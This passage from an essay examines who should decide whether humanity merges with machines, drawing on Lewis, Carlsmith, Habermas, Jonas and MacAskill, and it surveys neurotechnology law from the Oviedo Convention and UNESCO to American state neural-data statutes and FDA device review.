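People's willingness to adopt these technologies was a poor guide to how they wanted the government to treat them. About 44% chose the most popular option, keeping the technology legal but tightly controlled, and another 32% wanted moderate regulation. Only around 6% wanted a ban. Most people who would never adopt the technology did not want to stop others from adopting it.

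Technologies that raise productivity caused the most ethical concern but attracted the least demand for regulation. Respondents thought it unfair for access to depend on ability to pay, and they preferred subsidising users to taxing them. Immordino and colleagues conclude that people see productivity enhancement mainly as a problem of access. James Hughes predicted this, at least for Americans.

### Extinction and a very good future

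Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to disagree. Someone who counts only deaths would disagree, because with eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. Parfit's ranking makes sense only if one also counts the future that would be lost if no one survived to rebuild.

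*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined how 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities judged human extinction. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly caused it. The researchers conclude that an important reason is people's focus on the immediate death and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. When extinction meant losing a utopian future, participants did find it uniquely bad.

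These answers concern catastrophes, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge a future like Shiller's, in which nobody dies early. If people condemn catastrophes mainly for the deaths, they might mind a peaceful end much less. Or they might find it just as disturbing, with no deaths to distract them from the loss of humanity itself. The experiments mostly measure attitudes to what Torres calls Going Extinct.

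The effect of the utopian future does not favour the welfare aggregation view over Frick's view of humanity's value. The welfare aggregation view predicts the effect because a better future contains more welfare. Frick thinks humanity should survive in a flourishing state, so he could also expect people to care more about preserving a happier civilisation. But the result counts against the idea that people value survival equally whatever life would be like.

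It also leaves open whether it matters who lives in the utopia. Researchers could describe the same peaceful and creative society to several groups, telling one that its members are ordinary humans and the others that they are uploads, people with implants, or conscious AI systems with no human ancestors. They could then ask each group how bad it would be if that society never came about. Danaher's version of the asteroid story, which replaces human descendants with androids, is nearly such an experiment, and a survey could test whether it dismays people as much as he expects.

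### Whether shared judgements are moral evidence

All these studies measure opinion, so they can show which implants people would accept, which descriptions change their minds, and how hybrids can expect to be treated. Even if most respondents call an enhanced man robotic, their answers don't show what he feels. The studies also don't establish whether a majority may impose its view on people who disagree or on people not yet born.

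Yet philosophers often rely on shared judgements. Hoel's argument works only if readers recoil from *Brave New World*, and babies are a problem for the respect model only because nearly everyone thinks they are inviolable. When a philosopher writes that "we" would find a case horrifying, a survey can at least show whether people outside the profession do. Widespread judgements may also reflect something that no theory has yet put into words. They matter even more if Williams is right that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because what people care about after reflection would then be a large part of what makes humanity's future important.

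Agreement is strong evidence when people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority's reliability then rises with the size of the group. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If everyone takes their answer from the same source, such as a film about evil robots, the majority is no more reliable than that source.

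Nobody can say which of these cases applies to judgements about hybrids, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. History gives reason to distrust popular judgement, since large majorities have accepted slavery and the subjection of women, often while denying that the people they mistreated felt as deeply as they did. The tendency to deny enhanced people's emotions looks uncomfortably similar.

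People who are more sensitive to disgust tend to be more opposed to implants, but that isn't enough to dismiss their opposition. The correlation doesn't show that disgust produced the judgement, and even a judgement that began in disgust might be correct, as many people's first reaction to cannibalism presumably is. The same suspicion would also apply to supporters, whose approval may come from enjoying science fiction.

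A better test is whether a judgement changes for reasons that matter. When people think extinction is worse because humanity would miss out on a wonderful future, they are responding to what would be lost. When an advertising slogan makes them willing to take a drug that alters their personality, the drug has not changed, so their earlier reluctance and their new willingness are both weak evidence about whether taking it is wrong. It is harder to say whether the distinction between restoring and enhancing passes this test. A man who has lost his memory is worse off than one who never had a remarkable memory, which is a good reason to treat him first. But this does not clearly show that the second man would become less human by using the same device.

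The judgement that moral character makes people who they are holds up well, since it appears in responses to stories about transplants, pills and old friends and among the families of real patients. Its implications are less clear, because "He's not the same person" can mean that someone has changed beyond recognition or that the original person has literally ceased to exist. A woman who says that dementia has made her husband a stranger does not usually conclude that she is a widow, and she may keep caring for him for years because she thinks she still owes it to him.

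## Whether people alive now may choose the form of later generations

Even if everyone alive today agreed about merging, most of the people it would affect would have had no say, because they do not exist yet. Their ancestors will determine, by acting or doing nothing, what sort of bodies and minds they start life with. Some philosophers think making this choice deliberately would be a kind of tyranny, while others see it as an ordinary part of having descendants.

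### Lewis on the conquest of human nature

In *The Abolition of Man*, a book from the Second World War (republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), C. S. Lewis warns that humanity's "power over nature" is really a power that some people hold over others. He points out that paying for a flight gives a passenger no power of his own, because other people own the aeroplanes and can turn him away. Public ownership would not change this, because a government would then hold the power over its citizens and, without a world state, one nation would hold it over another.

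Earlier generations also hold power over later ones. This power has been limited so far because each generation rebels against some of what it inherits. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to its choice, however wonderful their machines were. Only a small group within that generation would make the choice, so the result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

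Lewis calls this group the Conditioners and says they would differ from parents and teachers in two ways. First, they would succeed in shaping people as they intended. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but mothers and the children themselves defeated most plans of that sort. Second, teachers used to be bound by the same morality they taught, whereas the Conditioners would decide which morality to produce. They would regard every sense of duty as something they could manufacture, so no duty could guide them, and they would follow whatever impulses they happened to have. Lewis thinks they would have no standard left by which to be good, though he does not assume that they would be wicked.

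His first reason applies directly to merging. A company that set the default level of patience or loyalty in children's implants would have a power that Locke lacked. His second reason depends on his belief in an objective morality, which he calls the Tao and finds in all the great traditions. He thinks any rule over others is tyranny without it.

### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the philosophy of AI, answers Lewis in his 2024 essay *On the Abolition of Man*. He takes the warning seriously because he thinks AI could soon put some people in a position like the Conditioners'. He also wants humanity to remain able to discover an objective morality if there is one. But he objects that Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in it. Even if its absence would be terrible, that would not show that it exists.

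Carlsmith also denies that people who reject objective morality have only their impulses to guide them. A woman who could make her descendants cruel can refuse because she cares about the people they would hurt. Lewis would object that she can't judge by her compassion when it is one of the things being judged. But she has to judge by something, and her compassion is still hers after she learns that a scientist could remove it.

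Lewis's argument would also make ordinary upbringing a form of tyranny. If there is no objective morality, a father who teaches his son to be generous is imposing his own preference, just as the Conditioners would. He can't avoid this by respecting the boy's values, because a small child has few settled ones. Carlsmith concludes that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad, since it would cover parents, friends and artists.

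He then distinguishes choosing who will exist from altering someone who already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. A passer-by diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. The passer-by has not broken into Alice's house and rewired her brain. He has not enslaved Bob either, since Bob can think for as long as he likes and then do what he most wants. If a man learned that a powerful being had created him because he would pursue exactly his present goals, he would be as free to quit his job as he was the day before.

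This is a convincing answer to the claim that shaping people's values always enslaves them, but it does not show that anyone who can shape the future has a right to. Carlsmith himself gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy would be as free as Bob, but the dictator would still have taken far more than his share of influence over the world.

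Merging would involve both kinds of choice. Parents who conceive a child to receive an implant are choosing who will exist. An employer who pressures a worker into getting an implant that changes what the worker cares about is altering someone who already exists. Ana's implant was chosen before her birth, but its maker can change it at will, so her case starts as the first kind of choice and could become the second at any time.

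People who would rather not choose what later generations are like can leave it to nature, but Carlsmith doubts that this is better in principle. If some people step back, chance, natural selection and everyone who did not step back will determine what later people are like. Nature gave people their capacity for love, but also smallpox and dementia. He grants that chance has the advantage of not putting one person under another's domination, so a man with a bad memory has nobody to resent for it. That is a reason to limit what designers may do, but refusing to act is still not neutral. If a government bans an implant that prevents dementia, the people who later develop the disease never agreed to the ban.

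### Habermas on designers and the people they design

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more about how genetic enhancement would affect relations between parents and children than about who would hold the power. In a review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*, Anderson (2005) explains his view that people owe one another an equal freedom to shape their own lives. Parents who design a child shape her life in a way she can never shape theirs, so she may be unable to see herself as their equal or as the author of her own life.

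Anderson illustrates this with a friend who was 7 feet 3 inches tall and so tired of strangers' questions that he had a T-shirt made saying he didn't play basketball. His height was an accident, but if his parents had chosen it in the hope of raising a basketball player, every such question would have reminded him of their plan. He could still have become a lawyer, but only by rejecting the life they had designed him for.

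*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) finds two arguments in Habermas's case against designing children before birth. The first is that designed children may feel unable to defy expectations built into their own bodies. This is a psychological prediction, and some children would surely not mind. The second is that everyone needs a beginning that no other person controlled. Habermas thinks people can stand back from their upbringing because they can regard themselves as having existed before it started, and that design before birth would take that away.

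One reply is that parents already shape their children. Habermas answers that upbringing is a form of communication. A teenager can argue with her parents about piano lessons and perhaps undo their effects, but she can't argue with a gene. Metapsychology's review, *The Future of Human Nature*, objects that upbringing begins at birth, when an infant understands nothing and can't answer. It also mentions parents who put very young children through intensive tennis training. A woman trained this way as a child can complain to her parents at twenty, but she can't get those years back. So the difference between genes and upbringing seems to be one of degree.

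Habermas allows genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would consent, as a doctor does with an unconscious patient. Anderson replies that whether a change is allowed then depends entirely on presumed consent, not on the inequality between designer and designed. Most parents who want a cleverer child also sincerely believe that she will thank them. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* adds that curing a disease before birth interferes with a child's beginning just as enhancement does. If cured children can still lead their own lives, then doing so doesn't require an untouched beginning.

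Blackford lists two further objections, that parents and children are unequal anyway and that modified people could claim political equality just as anyone else could. Once the child has grown up, political equality matters most, and a designed body need not prevent it.

An implant also differs from a gene because people can adjust it after birth. If Ana received full control of hers at sixteen, she could change what her parents chose much more effectively than a tall man can change his height. If the maker kept control, the inequality that troubled Habermas would last all her life. His argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should control an implant than for deciding whether a child may have one.

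### Jonas's duty that there continue to be human beings

Another German philosopher, Hans Jonas, asked what people owe to a future they can damage but not foresee. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argues that traditional ethics dealt with people living at the same time, such as neighbours, friends and enemies. The effects of modern technology spread across the Earth, accumulate and can't be undone, and people's ability to act grows faster than their ability to predict the results. He therefore thinks people's duties include recognising their own ignorance, and he says that the survival of the species is more than a matter of prudence.

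Jonas later turned this into a principle. As Theis (2019) summarizes it in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, people should act so that the effects of what they do are compatible with the permanence of true life on Earth. Jonas's reason, quoted in the online journal Philosophy World Democracy, is that responsibility obliges whoever bears it to make sure that others will exist to bear it in the future. He does not base the duty on the rights of future people, who have none if they never exist.

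In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, Tiarsmith (2013) thinks Jonas's argument fails but defends the duty. Without it, Tiarsmith says, theories of justice between generations face the paradox that a generation would wrong its descendants by leaving them a ruined world, but would wrong no one by ruining the world so thoroughly that nobody could be born. Tiarsmith also argues that anyone who thinks a moral principle is binding must want the conditions it depends on to continue, including the existence of people who can follow it.

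That last step is doubtful. People must keep their promises, but they have no duty to keep making new ones so that there are always some to keep. Likewise, a person could believe that everyone who exists must act responsibly without believing that someone must always exist. The paradox is more persuasive, though it may only show that ruining the world wrongs the people alive at the time.

Even if the duty is sound, it does not rule out merging. Hybrids who could reason and answer for their actions would preserve responsibility as well as people do now. The duty would forbid replacing humanity with Bostrom's networks of unconscious modules if nobody in them could answer for anything. The phrase "true life" might rule out more, but people alive now would have to define it, and would again be deciding for later people.

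Habermas's wider moral theory has a similar problem. As Anderson explains, it bases moral norms on open discussion among everyone they affect, and future people can't take part. Present people can appoint someone to speak for future people, but that person would have to guess what they will want. A guess that they will want to be able to decide for themselves is much safer than a guess about whether they will want implants.

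### Lock-in and the long reflection

Lock-in, a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change, would take that ability away. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the danger in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though far from certain. In the past, regimes changed because tyrants died, their heirs quarrelled, officials forgot the founder's intentions and neighbours invaded. Technology could remove all these sources of change. An uploaded ruler need not die, software could compare each official with a stored original and correct any drift, and a world government would have no neighbours to invade it.

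Lock-in can happen without anyone planning or imposing it. Suppose an implant makes people a little more trusting of implants, and everyone who has one gives one to their children. After a few generations, there may be nobody left who wants to stop. But a practice can last a long time without being locked in. The Latin alphabet has lasted more than two thousand years, yet a country that wants a different one can adopt it.

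MacAskill and Toby Ord (*The Precipice*) have proposed that humanity go through a "long reflection" before taking any steps that nobody could reverse. People would make the world safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is worth having. Under such a plan, a paralysed woman could have a removable implant now, but replacing the brains of a whole population would wait. Carlsmith likewise wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices, and wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

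There is a clear reason to wait, since a society can still merge later but may be unable to undo a complete merger. It is much less clear that anyone could make everyone wait. Competitors gain by moving first, which is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control such a contest. The arrangement would also have to hold for a very long time. If it had a 5% chance of breaking down each decade, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even odds of lasting a thousand years would require a failure rate below 0.7% a decade. A period of reflection lasting a few decades is therefore much more realistic than one lasting many centuries.

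Waiting also harms people who die of old age during the reflection, because they get nothing from its conclusions. Some of them might have accepted a risky, irreversible procedure to stay alive.

The hardest objection is about who would run the reflection. Some body would have to decide which steps are irreversible, stop people from taking them and decide when the reflection was over. It would have great power and a strong incentive to prolong the process. It could also choose who took part. If half the population had already merged reversibly, the body would have to decide whether to include them, and that decision might determine the answer. MacAskill acknowledges that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

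Part of this problem would disappear if nobody had to direct the thinking. Governments could agree on a short list of forbidden steps, such as altering children in ways they could never undo, and remove an item only after two votes held thirty years apart. Meanwhile, people would keep arguing about the future in universities, churches and bars. Nobody would have to certify that humanity had become wise, though this arrangement is much less than Ord and MacAskill hope for.

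### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, proposed a way to avoid imposing one generation's present opinions on later ones. In his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

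The idea is attractive because many wishes rest on mistakes. A man may oppose implants only because he believes they cause epilepsy. If they don't, respecting his opposition does not give him what he cares about. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes a traditional hope of this kind about Aristotle. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree. In that case, the later people who abolished it would have extended his values rather than defeated them, and he would be glad they did.

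Nobody knows whether Aristotle would have agreed, and values may have changed since his time mainly through competition and accident, as Hanson believes. What someone would want if he knew more may also depend on the order in which he learns things. If he meets a happy hybrid first, he may read later warnings as prejudice, but if he reads the warnings first, he may think the hybrid is deluded. If the two orders lead him to different conclusions, there is no single answer to what he would want, and the answer he gives will depend on who chooses the order.

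The method is especially awkward for a decision about merging. To find out what an unmerged woman would want if she thought a thousand times faster, the AI would have to model a mind much like the one that merging would give her, so it would in effect be asking her merged self whether that self should be created. Modeling her with only new information and more time would be fairer, but her answer might then be little better than the one she gives today.

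Carlsmith notes that the programmers who set up such a system would be rather like Lewis's Conditioners. They would decide whose wishes counted and what "knew more" meant. They would presumably include only people alive at the time, so the system would share power more widely within one generation but not with the next. Even the people included would not have agreed to anything. A prediction that a woman would consent to surgery is useful when she is unconscious and needs it, but it is no substitute for her consent when she is awake and refusing.

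### A majority that merging itself creates

Voting may not avoid these difficulties, because merging can change the views that a vote counts. Suppose that 30 people in a town of 100 approve of merging and 70 oppose it. Each year, five opponents merge because they can't otherwise keep their jobs, and after merging they approve. Nobody is born or dies, and nobody changes their mind for any other reason. The town is evenly split after four years, and a majority of 55 to 45 approves after five. After fourteen years, everyone approves.

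No argument has persuaded anyone. The result in year five depends on whom the town counts and when it asked them. The table shows this, assuming that the original 30 supporters have also merged.

| Rule for the vote in year five | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on their present opinion | 55 | 45 |
| Everyone's opinion before the merging began counts | 30 | 70 |
| Only people who have not merged vote | 0 | 45 |

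Requiring a two-thirds majority would only delay approval until year eight, when 70 people would be in favour. Even if only a third of the people who merge approved, supporters would still have a majority in year thirteen.

Electorates always change. Young people reach voting age, immigrants become citizens and voters learn from experience, and the losing side can't demand that the town keep counting the opinions people held a decade ago. If the five opponents who merged each year had done so because their neighbours' lives looked good, the totals would be the same, but the majority would deserve much more respect. This majority is suspect because people merged when refusing would have left them too badly off, and merging then caused them to approve of it.

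Approval afterwards is weak evidence even that the change was good because, as Carlsmith points out, almost any being is glad that it came into existence with the values it has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merged person has a 95% chance of approving if merging is good, and a 90% chance if it is bad but changes her standards. Someone who gave even odds that merging was good should raise his estimate to only about 51% if she approves, and lower it to 33% if she regrets it. Nobody knows how often people approve of a bad change, so asking thousands of merged people would not help much.

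Good evidence that a change had gone well would not make it legitimate. If a surgeon operates on a man who has refused, the surgeon has wronged him, even if the man is later delighted. The man might then forgive the surgeon, but his approval doesn't give the surgeon the right to operate on the next patient who refuses.

The town could remove the pressure by guaranteeing jobs for unmerged people, then see how many of the 25 switched their implants off. It could also hold the vote before large numbers merged, and require separate majorities among merged and unmerged people while both groups existed. Requiring both majorities would give the 45 a veto, which may seem unfair to the 55. The veto is easier to defend if it covers only steps that would bind the 45, such as a law requiring every school to assume its pupils have implants.

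### Who would be allowed to merge

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks about people who might want to merge but couldn't, rather than those who would have to merge against their will. Torres asks who would own the computers on which uploads lived, and whether billionaires and poor people, or supporters and opponents of the US president Donald Trump, would have the same chance to merge. Torres answers "Obviously not" to the second question, and expects the heads of technology companies to keep the digital afterlife for themselves, as they already keep to gated communities and private bunkers.

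This is plausible for uploading if it is very expensive, but less so for implants. Companies usually make more money by selling to everyone, as they did with phones, and Phoenix's prediction about the workplace depends on ordinary employees getting brain chips. The rich might instead buy better versions earlier, while other people get cheap ones with advertising or with terms that let the maker change them. People could then face both pressure and exclusion. A clerk might have to accept a basic implant to keep her job but be unable to afford the one that would get her promoted.

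The question about ownership is more serious. An upload who falls out with the owner of its computer may have nowhere to go, whereas a person with a body can leave a landlord. Lewis's point about the aeroplane applies with much greater force, since the owner could deny the upload its existence, not just a journey. Merging could put everyone on one team, as Altman hopes, and still leave open who would own the computers.

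Unequal access would also affect later decisions. If only a tenth of people could merge and they became far richer and more persuasive than the rest, they could control those decisions without ever becoming a majority. Wider access would reduce that risk, but merged people would become a larger share of voters sooner. A fair policy would therefore have to make merging affordable and also let people refuse it without serious hardship.

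### Comparing the possible deciders

The people and institutions that might decide each have a different weakness. The table compares them by who consents, what happens to those who refuse, and how easily anyone could undo the decision.

| Who decides | Consent | Effects on those who refuse | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, for themselves | Good, unless they are under pressure | They may lose work or standing as others merge | Good for a removable device, none for an upload with no body left |
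| Parents | The child can't give it | Their children may fall behind | Depends on whether the child can later remove or control the device |
| Firms | Customers accept terms they rarely negotiate | They lose the service, and perhaps jobs that assume it | Poor if the firm controls updates or closes down |
| States | Voters give it, but the outvoted do not | The law can protect them or compel them | Good for laws, less so for altered brains |
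| A world vote | The widest possible among the living | Nowhere to move if they lose | As for states, but with no other country to learn from |
| A singleton | Anything from full to none | No refuge outside it | Very poor if it turns out badly |
| Later generations, in reversible steps | Each generation gives it for its own step | Tolerable if unmerged life remains workable | The best, while the steps stay reversible |

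Adults should mostly decide for themselves whether to have a removable implant. But the opponents in the town each made an individual choice, and together those choices made it harder and harder for their neighbours to refuse. Parents have the best claim to decide for a child, because they know her and will live with the result. Their claim is weaker for changes that she could not reverse as an adult, unless those changes prevent severe illness.

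Firms may decide before governments do. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, argue that institutions always lag behind new behaviour, partly because they gain confidence in a rule only after watching many cases. By the time a state had seen enough cases of deep merging to write good rules, many of its voters might depend on the technology.

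States can protect people who refuse to merge with machines, which firms have little reason to do, but states can also force them to merge. Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to stop a Nazi from shooting five children by firing a dart that permanently made him kind, if there was no other way. The justification would be that he was about to commit murder, not that his values differed from other people's. Nobody has a reason to fire the dart at a woman who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. Refusing to merge is just as peaceful, so a state may not alter people merely because they would fit in better.

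A vote of the whole world would be fairer to the living than a decision by one company or country, but it would still leave out nearly everyone affected. If 100 million people were born each year for the next million years, the eight billion alive now would be about one in 12,500 of the total. Carlsmith notes that this holds for any process confined to one generation, however democratic. A singleton would have the power to enforce the result, but that would not increase the number of people who had agreed to it.

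Deciding in reversible steps comes closest to giving later people a say, because each generation could then make its own choice. But a step can become irreversible without anyone noticing. An implant that a surgeon could remove in an hour is not really optional if every job requires it and no school still teaches people to work without one. Keeping the choice open would mean paying for decades to maintain schools that teach people to work without implants, and jobs that don't require them, for people who might never want either.

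## Who decides today under law and regulation

No treaty gives anyone authority over whether humanity merges with machines. Existing law covers narrower matters, mainly human genes, brain data and the safety of particular devices. It leaves most other choices to companies, doctors and patients.

### Texts about humanity as a whole

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted two relevant declarations in 1997. One is about the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones, and the United Nations cites it as part of its long record of concern for people not yet born. In the other, UNESCO proclaimed that the human genome underlies "the fundamental unity of all members of the human family" and is, in a symbolic sense, "the heritage of humanity". According to a UNESCO booklet, the genome declaration has "no binding force".

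Later texts are more explicit about people who don't exist yet. A draft of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* defines them as those "who will inherit this planet". The *Maastricht Principles*, published by the human rights organisation GI-ESCR, extend human rights to future as well as present members of the human family. On that view, Ana's grandchildren already have rights. But they can't go to court, so somebody alive now has to decide what those rights require.

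The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's (1997) treaty on human rights and medicine, comes closer to governing what humans may become. Article 13 allows modification of the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes" and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The Council's *Genome editing technologies* describes the convention as the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine.

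The Oviedo Convention binds only the states that have joined it. Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes that it has been in force since 1999 and that Germany and the United Kingdom are outside it, though both forbid heritable editing under their own laws. The United States has not joined either. In 2021 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee concluded that new editing techniques did not justify changing Article 13, according to a statement that the Center republished. The member states have therefore decided on behalf of their citizens' descendants. C. S. Lewis feared this kind of authority over later generations, though here the states have used it to prevent changes to the genome.

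Article 13 would hardly affect merging. Electrodes don't alter genes, so a family could give every child an implant for ten generations without breaking any rule about the genome. Article 13 might apply to a method that relied on genes, such as the gene therapy in early reports about Merge Labs. If the therapy counted as modifying the genome, a doctor in a country bound by the convention could offer it to a paralysed man but not to a healthy man who wanted a quicker mind. Article 13 wouldn't stop the same doctor from putting electrodes in the healthy man's brain, even if they changed him far more.

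### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices that interact with the nervous system, from headbands to brain implants. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation calls on states to prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" on people to enhance themselves with neurotechnology, as well as enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. It also calls on them to publish guidance on which other uses are acceptable.

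A guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions sets out more specific rules. Under these rules, healthy children should not receive neurotechnology to improve their performance, which would rule out the scheme that produced Ana. Employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology, and each worker should be free to opt out at any time.

None of this is legally binding. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it could still lead to binding rules, because an earlier UNESCO recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

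The ban on indirect pressure would be hard to put into practice. A state can punish an employer who orders staff to get implants, but in Phoenix's prediction about the workplace, a woman notices that colleagues with implants get promoted, and nobody orders her to get one. To remove that pressure, a state would have to stop employers from rewarding better work, or restrict the implants themselves. The ban on enhancement that undermines identity also needs a test for what counts as undermining it, since a change that makes one person feel they have lost themselves can make another feel more like themselves.

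### American state laws on neural data

The United States has no federal statute specifically about neural data, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. The federal medical privacy law covers data that doctors and hospitals collect, but most consumer devices collect data outside medical settings.

Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reported that five states had passed their own laws by the summer of 2026: Colorado and California (2024), Connecticut and Montana (2025), and Vermont (2026). Delaware became the sixth on 2 September, when its governor signed a law that takes effect in January 2027.

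Most of these laws add neural data to the sensitive information that consumer privacy law already covers (*U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a 2026 briefing note to Vermont legislators). California defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system, and consumers there can make a company limit its use of neural data to what it reasonably needs to provide the service they asked for (*State of Mind*, Risk Management Magazine, 2026). Delaware goes further and will require companies to get a person's consent before processing their neural data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

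Delaware's data privacy law might not apply to implant makers for some time. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports that the law covers businesses that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers in a year, or 5,000 if more than a fifth of their revenue comes from selling personal data. Neuralink has a few dozen trial participants across several countries, so it would fall far below either threshold unless it held data on many other people.

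Colorado, California and Montana have laws that protect brain data. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, worries about what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, adds that the three states' laws don't regulate any AI that might use the data. The laws also have little bearing on devices that send signals into the brain. A company could keep every recording secret and still adjust a stimulator to change what its user wants.

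The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality". Another is a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology, which would matter to anyone who wanted an implant switched off.

The Act does not define any of these terms or set a penalty. The version that the lower house passed, *H.814* (2026), did define some, such as "brain-computer interface". Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists H.814 among the bills that would have let individuals sue, but the final Act does not give them that right. The state's advisory council on AI must suggest definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027, so it will advise on which mental functions are critical to personality. Its members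 include the state treasurer and appointees of the state's medical society, teachers' union and social workers' association.

How much the right protects patients will depend largely on what counts as unauthorised. Mr. B. agreed to electrodes that would relieve his OCD, but the treatment also made Johnny Cash his favourite singer, an effect nobody had asked him about. If his consent covered every effect of the treatment, the right would protect patients only from surgeons and companies who acted without any permission. If it covered only the effects his doctors had mentioned, they might have broken the law by changing his taste in music.

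| Law or text | Whom it binds | What it protects | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | States that have joined | The genome, including that of descendants | Forbidden by genetic means |
| UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation | Nobody | Privacy, freedom of thought and identity | States should forbid pressure to enhance and some uses |
| Neural data laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware and Montana | Businesses that the privacy law covers | Privacy | No rules |
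| Vermont's Act | Unclear, since it has no penalties | Privacy, mental integrity and personality | No specific rules |

### Whether the brain needs rights of its own

Special rights for the brain may be unnecessary if older rights already cover it. *Cognitive frontiers* lists rights that neurotechnology could endanger, including privacy and freedom of thought. Governments have already promised to respect both in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A critic of special rights can argue that courts should apply existing rights to any new device that threatens them. For example, a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault whether the operation is on a brain or a knee.

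Neural data is also hard to define. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* questions whether mental privacy is separate from other kinds of privacy, and notes that the category could in theory include anything that reveals mental activity. Suppose a headband's readings show that a man is depressed, and his phone company infers the same thing from how he types. California's definition covers the readings but not the inference from his typing. UNESCO's recommendation also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate if someone can use them to infer mental states. A broad definition covers much of what phones already collect, but narrowing it can leave the same information unprotected. The states haven't agreed whether neural data is health, biometric, employment or consumer data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains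 Momentum Across the States*.

These are good reasons to protect people's secrets however a company learns them, but weaker reasons to reject a right not to have one's mind altered. The maker of Ana's implant could change her with a software update, without touching her, so it is less clear that the law on assault would apply. Also, governments made the covenant's promises, and Ana's complaint would be against a company. *Cognitive frontiers* cites the Australian Human Rights Commission's view that without clear rules, people may lose control over their own thinking.

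A right that applies only to the brain may be too narrow. A law against covert manipulation by any means would protect Ana and also people who use biased writing assistants. But advertisers, teachers and friends all try to influence people, and a court would struggle to say which of them had gone too far. It could much more easily identify a device that acts inside someone's head. A narrow right against unauthorised alteration by such devices therefore seems worth having, as long as it doesn't prevent OCD patients from choosing treatment that is meant to change how they think.

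### One implant from first trial to sale

Medical device approval will largely determine which implants people can get, whatever their formal rights. The table shows how an implant like Neuralink's moves through the American system.

| Stage | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company and its investors | What to build, and for which patients |
| Permission for a trial | The FDA and an ethics committee | Whether the risks to participants are acceptable |
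| Joining the trial | The surgeon and the patient | Whether the patient is suitable and consents |
| Permission to sell | The FDA | Whether the implant is safe and effective enough for its stated use |
| Payment | Medicare and private insurers | Whether to cover the cost |
| Use after approval | The hospital, the surgeon and the patient | Whether this patient should have it |
| Software updates | The company, with FDA approval for major changes | What the implant will do next |

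Under FDA regulations, ethics committees reviewing an implant study should not count the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. This rule keeps a committee from blocking useful research because it dislikes the politics, but it also means that the one body in the process with a duty to think about ethics does not consider what merging humans with machines would do to society.

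Researchers don't necessarily make up for this. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of clinical studies of brain devices that adjust themselves, found limited engagement with substantive ethical principles and too little attention to patients' perspectives. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* describes a report in which a former presidential commission on bioethics recommended giving ethical perspectives a clear place on review boards. More ethicists would help participants, but the question about society would remain outside the boards' job if they still had to ignore long-range effects.

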